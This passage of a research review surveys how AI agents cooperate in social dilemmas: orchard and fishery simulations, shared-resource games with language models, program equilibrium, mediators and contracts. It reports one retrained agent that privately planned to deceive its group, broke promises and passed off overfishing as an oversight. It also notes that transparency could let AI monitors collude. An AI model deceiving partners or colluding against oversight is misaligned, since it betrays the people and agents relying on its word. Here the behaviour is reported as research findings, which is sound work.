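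### Simulated orchards and fisheries

Cooperation is a single choice in a matrix game, but in a video game an agent has to carry it out through hundreds of movements. Video games also let researchers observe forms of conflict that a two-action game leaves out. The agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates and lets them respond to images of their surroundings.

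In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues created a game called Gathering. Two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing earned nothing directly, but it left the shooter alone with the apples. The agents learned to gather side by side when apples were plentiful, but fired at each other much more often when apples were scarce.

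More patient agents were also more aggressive, except when apples were very abundant. An agent has to spend time aiming before it can harvest undisturbed, so aggression is more attractive to a patient agent. Patience had this effect in a game where agents competed for a shared resource but did not need to hold back to prevent lasting damage, because the apples in Gathering grew back at a fixed rate however many the agents took.

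Damage lasts in the orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied. Independent learners first stripped it but harvested more after further training, partly because they learned to remove one another with a beam. This left fewer agents picking at any one time, so the apples could grow back.

The layout of the orchard affected how the agents did this. Where walls left a patch with a single entrance, one agent could guard the entrance and harvest the patch slowly. These territories made the orchard more sustainable but distributed the apples less equally. A healthy resource is poor evidence that agents have learned restraint towards one another, because an agent that has excluded everyone else faces the same incentives as one harvesting alone.

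The simulated fishers studied by Danassis and colleagues had no beam and could see only their own history. The common signal helped because they could base a timetable on it, learning to harvest at different points in the repeating sequence and leave time for the stock to recover. When many fishers learn at once, one fisher's restraint has little visible effect, so a shared schedule may be easier to learn than voluntary restraint by everyone at the same time.

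Later test suites separate these ways of protecting a resource. *SocialJax* (2025) includes three versions of an apple orchard. In the open version, all agents can reach the apples and have to leave the last ones in a patch so that more can grow. The closed version has two rooms with one entrance each, so agents can keep others out. In the partnership version, particular agents have to defend a room. A learner that does well only in the closed orchard has probably learned to exclude others, while success in the open orchard is better evidence of restraint.

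*SocialJax* also includes Clean Up, in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples but depend on a public good. In other games, an agent can harm another player by taking a coin, or choose between mushrooms that benefit only itself and mushrooms that benefit others. Researchers can use these games together to test whether a learning method produces cooperation in general or only solves one kind of dilemma.

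Melting Pot, an earlier suite from DeepMind, tests agents with partners they did not train with. This is a harder test than achieving a high group reward at the end of training. The rematched pricing programs had achieved a high group reward, but most of their cooperation disappeared as soon as they were paired with programs they had not trained with.

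## Language-model agents in repeated and shared-resource games

A language-model agent has probably learned about overfishing from its training data before its first move, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover by trial and error that an empty lake yields no fish. The language-model agent can also talk to the other agents. Much of the research on whether this knowledge and communication help uses GovSim, the simulated fishery behind the lake example in the first section.

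### A year at the lake

In GovSim, five copies of a model share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

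Keeping to the sustainable catch of 10 tons a month gives each agent 120 tons over the year. If they all take as much as they can in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

An agent that cares only about its own catch during the game has a reason to take as much as it can in month 12, because fish left in the lake after that are worth nothing to it. If the other four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth can take 60. If all five try to take as much as they can, they split the lake and get 20 tons each.

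This also affects month 11, because a ton left in the water that month grows to at most 2 tons, and an agent's share of that is 0.4 tons. The agent does better by taking the ton immediately. The same is true in every earlier month, so self-interested agents who all know when the game ends should empty the lake in month 1. An agent with the lake to itself would collect both tons, so it would wait until month 12.

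If the fishing has no known end, restraint can be an equilibrium. Suppose everyone responds to any overfishing by emptying the lake. Keeping to 10 tons is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. The most an agent can get by breaking the agreement is 60 tons, assuming the others still land their 10 tons each. Restraint is therefore better when

10/(1 − δ) > 60, which simplifies to δ > 5/6.

### Greed or poor foresight?

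Piatti and colleagues ran 15 trials per model in 2024, five in the fishery and five in each of two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 trials. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never lasted the year and typically exhausted the resource within two months. The agents in those eight models' trials ended up with 20 to 24 tons each, close to what backward induction predicts.

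These models were probably not reasoning backwards from month 12. When Piatti and colleagues asked models, without any group interaction, how much they would catch, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 percent of the time. Accuracy on this question accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't prove that this skill made them survive longer, but it suggests many agents emptied the lake because they didn't foresee the result.

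Among the models that sometimes succeeded, agents overused the resource by 22 percent more when they couldn't communicate. When they could, they mostly negotiated or shared information, and only about 1 percent of their remarks were excuses or punishments. The agents that succeeded seem to have relied on agreed limits much more than on threats.

Piatti and colleagues also added a one-sentence reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made groups last four months longer on average. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "What if everybody did that?" is a test of whether an action is acceptable. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed the improvement but traced most of it to the number in the reminder, which told agents how much they could sustainably take. Explicit numerical advice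 consistently worked better than abstract ethical prompts.

*Kant-Q* (2026) builds the moral question into a reinforcement-learning rule. The algorithm learns one catch for all the agents, so each agent in effect chooses as if everyone will do the same. An extra ton per agent then means 2 tons less for each agent next month, instead of 0.4 tons less. With δ = 0.9, the best choice at a full lake is 10 tons per agent. Groups of 5 and of 200 both learned this and caught the maximum of 120 tons per agent over 12 months. But the rule removes the dilemma by assuming that all agents take the same catch. An agent free to choose its own catch could still gain by taking more if the others responded only to the size of the stock.

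### What newer models do

Silverio and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason, could sustain the shared resource, which contradicts the 2024 finding that only the largest models could. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, likewise found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on being told the limits explicitly.

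Agents still often fail, even when there is enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave eight models a version of the fishery in which each agent needs 7 tons a month. An agent that falls short must use its savings, and if they run out, it leaves the game permanently. The five agents need 35 tons between them, and the lake can supply 50. All five survived in only 21 of the 40 runs. The table shows results for five of the models.

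| Model | Runs lasting 12 months without starvation | Average months completed | Months in which the group overfished | Average agents left at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10.0 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 11.0 | 21% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 12.0 | 0% | 1.6 |

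GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took exactly the minimum they needed, leaving 15 tons a month that they could safely have caught. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but most of them starved even though the lake could have fed them all. This would look like a success if only the fish stock were measured. The ranking is rough because each model had only five runs. All of these models are small or have since been replaced by stronger ones.

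Equal agents did better in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), but they also had less to gain from taking more. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. An agent earns 1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore adds 1 to its payoff but immediately subtracts 0.75. Groups of GPT-5, o3 and three other models preserved the pool for all 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two of five runs.

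Borah then made one agent a king, who chooses last and may take everything the others leave. If each agent takes $15, each earns 20 a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. A king who instead takes the remaining $75 earns 25 once and then nothing. With a king, GPT-5 groups lasted 3.8 rounds on average and never reached the end. A GPT-4o-mini king took nearly everything in the first round, which hurt the king as well as the others, so self-interest alone doesn't explain it. In successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, which is roughly what a selfish agent that understood the game would do.

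### When there isn't enough for everyone

Agents may preserve a resource simply because they have no need to overuse it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Draining the Energy Commons* by changing only how fast a resource renews itself. Four copies of a model each manage electricity for a small user that has more power than it needs by day and too little at night. After using its own surplus, each user is short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 kilowatt-hours for the group. Each user can draw on a shared reserve, cut some of its demand, or buy from the grid. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrows fastest when it is half full.

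Each agent had instructions to maintain its own service for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could supply later. It had no instruction to cooperate. The agents couldn't talk or see what the others had taken, and they didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below the level at which it regrows fastest.

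| Group's demand compared with fastest regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At 120 percent, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. A small sacrifice would have avoided this. At its fastest, the reserve regrows by 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, 1.83 less than the group's demand. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, each agent could have closed the gap by cutting its night-time demand by less than 5 percent.

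Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these results with calculations for selfish users who plan ahead. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, such users preserve the reserve even at 120 percent. With a δ of 0.90, they run it down. The models' results were close to those calculated for a δ of 0.90 to 0.92. This doesn't mean that the models discount the future at that rate, because poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

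These agents interacted repeatedly, depended on a shared resource, had a continuing goal and didn't know when the game would end. All four conditions loosely held, but cooperation still failed once it required a sacrifice. This suggests that the conditions together aren't enough to produce cooperation, although agents that can't see or talk to one another have little chance to reward restraint.

Rehm's agents could do both, and in some runs they could also make laws. An agent could propose a law as a short computer program, which took effect if a majority voted for it. With a healthy lake, law-making raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, law-making hardly helped. Only 1 run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did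 without them.

A lake of that size yields 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. The group could avoid starvation if someone left early, and agents often proposed laws that would remove members. But of the 118 bills that named who would go, 91 would have removed at least two members, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents voted for these bills 6 percent of the time when they were to be removed and 18 percent when they were not. Starting the group with 100 tons of savings raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents could then support one another until the end instead of having to decide who would leave.

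### One agent can ruin a group

A group of cooperative agents may not stay cooperative when a different kind of agent joins. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues took established groups of GPT-4o agents and added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53 to 33 percent. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a much larger effect. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI. One set of articles described users who mostly want to help others, and the other described users who mostly want to exploit others. Neither set was about fishing. They then put one of the retrained agents in the GovSim fishery with four ordinary ones.

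| Group | Runs lasting 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Four ordinary, one trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four ordinary, one trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| Five trained on helpful users | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Five trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

In its first month, the agent trained on exploitative users caught 23.3 tons on average, while each of the others caught 10. In every run, it privately planned to mislead the others that month. When it promised a limit, it broke the promise 82 percent of the time. In one run, it decided on 12 tons because the excess would look like a minor oversight, and later told the others it hadn't meant to upset the balance.

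The four ordinary agents had few ways to stop the retrained one. GovSim has no fines or exclusion, and retaliating by catching more fish speeds up the collapse. In the same run, the retrained agent began by taking 30 tons, which left 60 in the lake the next month. When the others objected, it agreed to a limit of 10 tons. That limit would have been safe with a full lake, but with 60 tons left, the five agents could safely take only 6 tons each.

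Groups trained entirely on helpful users did worse than ordinary groups. The extra training also lowered the agents' performance on some other tests and caused formatting errors in their answers, so these groups may have been less competent rather than less cooperative.

Agents can also influence each other for the better. Curvo and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that stronger models in mixed groups could lead weaker ones to behave like them. A weak model can learn the sustainable catch from a stronger one, but an agent that plans to exceed a limit it understands needs a different response.

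### Shared rules and successful neighbours

Agents in most of these games know how the resource grows. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), they don't. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing and has to learn the consequences from experience. It can see how well some of the others did, give up some of its own payoff to punish one of them, and propose a rule for the group. All the agents then vote on the proposals.

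Some agents started with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others started with the belief that they should catch as much as possible. The fish reproduced slowly in one version of the game and quickly in another. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

In the slow lake, groups of larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic beliefs, while smaller models failed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the fast lake, altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved because they caught too little. DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to 50 rounds by gradually adjusting its effort, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds. Altruistic starting beliefs therefore help only if the agent can still learn how much restraint the resource requires.

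Gupta and colleagues also tried removing the vote, the information about others' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from successful neighbours lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Copying a successful neighbour can spread overfishing, because the agent with the largest catch in a given month may be doing the most damage. Voting worked much less well for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 17 rounds with a vote alone.

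### Repeated games without a resource

In repeated games without a shared resource, agents can only respond to one another. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025) that GPT-4, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, kept defecting against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, as the grim trigger strategy would. GPT-4 was more willing to cooperate again when told that the other player might make mistakes. People in noisy games also forgive because a defection may be a mistake, but they usually work out for themselves that forgiving is worthwhile.

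Models also react to a partner's record, although not always in proportion to it. Kumar and colleagues let models send any part of $10 to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some. After a record of ten exchanges in which a person had returned little, a model trained on exploitative users sent that person $0.08 on average. When a random device had the same record, the model sent $7.19. The expected return should be similar in both cases, so the model was reacting to who controlled the money as well as to the likely return.

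*Reasonably Reasoning AI Agents Can Avoid Game-Theoretic Failures* (2026) proves that agents which form beliefs about others from past play, and learn to respond well to those beliefs, eventually play close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. But constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated donation game, so better reasoning of this kind can make agents more predictable to one another without making them more cooperative.

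Rivalry between groups may favour cooperation. Tonini and Galke, in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), organised agents into teams for a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Cooperation rose substantially, even in first encounters, when agents interacted repeatedly within their teams and the teams also competed with each other. This is one of the few language-model experiments to look for a combined effect of two conditions, but group rivalry isn't one of the four conditions this report considers. Rivalry is also risky if one team's cooperation comes at another's expense.

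### Does reasoning make agents free-ride?

Several studies have found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a repeated public goods game in which they could pay to sanction one another. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 tended to free-ride, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high. Rehm cites several reports with similar findings, including *CoopEval*, which compares ways to sustain cooperation.

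The GovSim studies found the opposite. Reasoning models preserved the lake better than similar models without reasoning training. Rehm's agents also did better when they could reason at length. When the lake was too small to support everyone, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All 11 successful runs involved reducing the number of members, so reasoning helped the groups survive but did not make them kinder.

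A likely explanation is that careful calculation leads to different choices in the two games. In a public goods game, an agent usually gets back less than it contributes, so calculation favours free-riding unless later rewards or punishments outweigh the saving. In the fishery, an agent that calculates will first find that taking everything earns 20 tons when restraint could earn 120. Reasoning could therefore reduce cooperation where agents were being generous without thinking, and increase it where they were overfishing by mistake. A good test would be to give the same models both games, with and without a known last round.

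This explanation is incomplete. Gemini, GPT and Grok faced the same incentives in the energy experiment, but more reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 percent and made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

Free-riding can't explain every failure to cooperate either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests ten agents whose tasks require information held by others, and who are prompted to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents lose nothing by sharing, so there is no dilemma. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that capable models can fail even in this setting. A low rate of cooperation therefore isn't enough to show that a model is selfish.

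### Are these games too simple?

Results from fishing games with small models may reveal little about advanced agents in real systems. The claim that only the largest models could sustain a resource held for less than two years. The games are also familiar, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a model may recall a cooperative strategy from its training when the rewards are explicit, which is part of why they hid the rewards.

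Small changes in wording can greatly change agents' decisions. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a lake too small for everyone. They accepted removal 34 percent of the time with no extra comment, 91 percent with an added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent with one about self-interest. The incentives were the same each time, which supports Perrault and Wilder's warning about relying on a single prompt.

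One remedy is to study properties of agents that might carry over from one setting to another, such as whether they foresee long-term damage, keep promises or overvalue immediate gains. Researchers can then use the fishery to measure a property and test whether the measurement predicts behaviour elsewhere. Piatti and colleagues' separate tests of foresight are a start, but they can't distinguish foresight from general ability. Kumar and colleagues' design is stronger because they changed the training and observed effects in both trust games and the fishery. With OLMo-3.1-32B, a single agent trained on exploitative users had a similar effect, but ordinary groups were much less stable to begin with.

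Whether a promise-keeping agent preserves a lake depends on what the group has promised, and a property such as promise-keeping, measured in one model, may disappear in its successor. Simple games remain useful for studying how such a property interacts with incentives, because a researcher can change one rule and run the game again. However, they are a poor basis for estimating how often deployed agents will cooperate.

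### Which conditions the experiments vary

The shared-resource experiments all use repeated play. Most vary the resource or the agents, but none removes the repetition while keeping the resource.

| Study | Repetition | Shared resource | Agents' goals | What the agents don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Up to 12 months | Same growth rule throughout | One newcomer is selfish | Varied by stating the sustainable limit |
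| Rehm | Up to 12 months | Capacity varies | Varied by short notes, in separate votes | Varied by what a ballot reveals |
| Borah | Up to 12 rounds | Access varies | Same for all | In one version, the king can lie about the pool |
| Gupta and colleagues | Up to 50 rounds | Growth rate varies | Starting beliefs vary | Payoff rule always hidden |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Always 24 rounds | Renewal rate varies | Same for all | End always hidden |
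| Kumar and colleagues | Up to 12 months | Same growth rule throughout | One agent's training varies | Same for all |

Gupta and colleagues come closest to varying two conditions together, because they combine each growth rate with selfish, mixed and altruistic groups. But selfish and altruistic beliefs can last equally long, so their experiment tests what agents care about, not how long their goals last. Among the experiments on long-lived goals, *The Energy Society* changes whose energy an agent values, and Perrault and Wilder's identity study changes which successor it might care about, but neither varies how a shared resource responds to use.

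An informal experiment described in a September 2026 blog post combined rough versions of all four conditions. Agents trying to survive drew on a shared pool of tokens without knowing when it would refill. In one run they shared notes, and in another tokens were stolen. Two runs with such different outcomes can't show which conditions mattered, if any.

A proper test would be fairly easy to build from GovSim by varying four conditions. The same agents could stay at the lake throughout, or new ones could replace them each month. The stock could depend on last month's catch or return to 100 tons regardless. The prompt could define an agent's score as this month's catch alone or as the catch of everyone who later fishes for the same owner. The growth of the fish could be fixed or random. These options give 16 versions, and running each 20 times would take 320 runs, compared with 180 in the energy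 experiment.

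## Cooperation without repetition or a shared resource

The one-round donation game meets none of the four conditions. Its players never meet again, share no resource, have no later payoffs to protect and know exactly how the game works. If self-interested agents can cooperate in it, none of the conditions is necessary for cooperation. The earlier proof that such agents defect assumes that they can't see how a partner will choose or bind themselves to a choice in advance, but software agents can sometimes do both.

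### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player submits a program to play the donation game, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by replacing only their own. The simplest cooperative example is two copies of the program from the first section that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this program CliqueBot.

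With b = 3 and c = 1, two copies of CliqueBot earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium whenever b is larger than c. The discount factor, δ, doesn't affect this result because there is no later round. The equilibrium does depend on the players being unable to change their programs' moves afterwards. If they could, each would wait for the programs to match and then defect.

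CliqueBot is brittle because it compares text instead of behaviour. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains to Filan that one extra space breaks cooperation, and so does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect". For their agents to cooperate this way, two companies would have to agree on every character of the code and update it at the same moment.

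A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and if its proof system is sound, no program can exploit it, because it cooperates only when the other program will too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

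Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if they can search long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. DUPOC's code guarantees that if the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, it is true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The same logic can also produce defection. Two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection prove that they will defect and then do so, even though their rule looks more generous than DUPOC's.

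Programs can also simulate each other. Oesterheld's version cooperates without looking with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The random cooperation is there to stop two such programs from simulating each other forever. If a player's program cooperates with probability p, this opponent cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Raising p therefore pays when

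(1 − ε)b > c, which simplifies to 1 − ε > c/b.

This is the grim trigger condition with 1 − ε in place of δ. Oesterheld compares the method to an instantaneous tit-for-tat.

Program games also have a folk theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that, under this theorem, a single round can produce outcomes that usually require repetition. As in repeated games, some of these outcomes are very unequal.

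Language models can read strategic code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 percent of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings. The models also wrote programs to play each other, but they could revise these programs over ten rounds of submissions, so those games don't show what models would do in a single encounter.

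Full access to another company's agent is unlikely, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both how much cooperation was possible in equilibrium and how much emerged as successful programs became more common. They regard this as a possible danger, because two AI systems meant to report each other's misbehaviour could use the same information to collude.

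### Cooperating with similar agents

To cooperate, agents may need to know only how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference between the two agents is no larger than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, their agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20 percent of the time, because the threshold is lower and the measured difference is higher. The other agent defects 10 percent of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other agent's, so it does better keeping its threshold at 1. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, and neural networks that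 started from random settings generally learned it. They reached partial cooperation only after training that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

In that model, each agent reacts to a measurement that the other agent's choice affects. A more controversial argument doesn't require such a reaction. If two agents reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Suppose an agent expects that if it switches from cooperating to defecting, its partner will also switch with probability s. Defecting then saves the agent c but loses it sb on average, so cooperating is better when s > c/b.

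Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, while causal decision theorists reject it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0 to 100 percent.

Six models defected at a score of 0 percent and cooperated fully at 100 percent, switching to full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent but never at 100 percent, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and rarely mentioned the group's welfare, so kindness probably doesn't explain the pattern.

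The source of the score affected the models' decisions much less. In a follow-up, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified these scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. An agent that could invent a high score could exploit such partners.

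Telling models that they are playing themselves has even less predictable effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game. Each model could contribute up to 10 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. Some models were told that their partner was "another AI agent", while others were told, falsely, that it was themselves.

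GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it believed it was playing itself when both models had instructions to prioritise the common good, and 3 points more when both had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Both differences nearly disappeared after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the partner's identity. In a further experiment with groups of four copies of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing copies of itself and had instructions to prioritise the common good. All these games had 20 rounds, so they show that a partner's identity can change behaviour, but not that it can replace repetition.

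### Simulations in place of rounds

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, consider two agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. One simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate. If the simulated agents see no simulation themselves, any agent that sees one knows that it is real and that its partner can no longer react, so it defects.

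In an extended version, the simulated agents may also watch a simulation, and so on. At each level, the computer runs another simulation with probability p and otherwise has the agents act immediately. No agent can tell whether it is real or simulated. The deepest pair acts first, and each pair above sees what the pair below it did before acting. The real pair acts last, and only its choices affect payoffs.

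Suppose everyone cooperates unless they have seen a defection. An agent about to act is real with probability 1 − p, in which case defecting gains c. With probability p it is simulated, and the real agents will eventually see its defection and defect too, which costs its real counterpart b − c. Cooperating is better when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b.

This is again the condition for grim trigger. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the whole game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one with δ = p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last, so the repetition needn't take place in real time. But as in ordinary repeated games, constant defection is also an equilibrium, and so are arrangements in which one agent extorts the other. If the agents know the maximum number of simulations, cooperation unravels as it does when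 they know the last round.

This route also requires versions of two other conditions, environmental uncertainty and long-lived goals. The agents have to be uncertain whether they are real or simulated, which may be hard to arrange if a capable agent can test its surroundings. A simulated agent also has to care about the payoff of a real agent that will act after it has finished, which is much like having a long-lived goal. The models in Perrault and Wilder's experiments didn't always value their copies' payoffs as their own.

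### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that can act for the players under a plan they know in advance. In the donation game, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates earns 2 if the other player also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. The mediator works much like CliqueBot, but the players only have to choose the same mediator, not write identical code.

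A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting earns 0, because the two payments cancel. So each player does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Any payment larger than c would work, provided someone can observe defections and collect the payment.

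*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium of a fully observed stochastic game maximizes the group's total payoff. The folk theorems for repeated games offer no such guarantee. But the total can still be shared very unequally, and the result depends on the rules for proposing and accepting contracts.

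### How the mechanisms compare

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these mechanisms with repetition and reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points.

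Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and players could see what had happened in the last three. Under mediation and contracts, the models proposed and voted on mediators or contracts, then played a single round. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

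| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, also showing past partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition helped a lot, but contracts and mediation scored higher without it. The gap between repetition and mediation is within the margins of error, and the differences between all three nearly disappeared after selection. Repetition's lower initial score may therefore be due more to the weaker models than to repetition itself. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes randomised just to stay unpredictable.

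Reputation led to much less cooperation than repetition, even though in theory it can also sustain full cooperation. Giving models more information about past partners didn't help, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

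We can't tell from these scores which mechanism is best in general. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points out that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that reputation might do better if agents could agree on how to interpret a record. The comparison also leaves out what it would take to set up a trustworthy mediator or a system for enforcing contracts, neither of which repetition needs.

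### Training on a team reward

Developers can also produce cooperation by training every agent on the group's total reward. In the donation game, the total is 4 if both players cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating always adds 2 to each agent's reward. A reinforcement learner can therefore learn to cooperate in games that last a single round, with no memory and no concern for the future. This is harder in a large team, because one agent's effect on the total is difficult to distinguish from everyone else's.

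During training, each agent's own reward already includes the benefit to the others, so it faces no dilemma, and its cooperation isn't a counterexample to a claim about self-interested agents. In a repeated game, an agent gives up c because it expects to receive more later, and it should stop if that return disappears.

The two kinds of cooperation can look identical until the incentives change. An agent trained on a team reward may keep helping in a game that rewards it individually, because training reinforced helping itself. Such training could explain why some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to get information for others during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. To tell the two kinds apart, an experimenter could pair an agent with a partner that can never return the favour and see whether the agent still cooperates. An agent that does may still help only its own team, and harm outsiders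 in the process.

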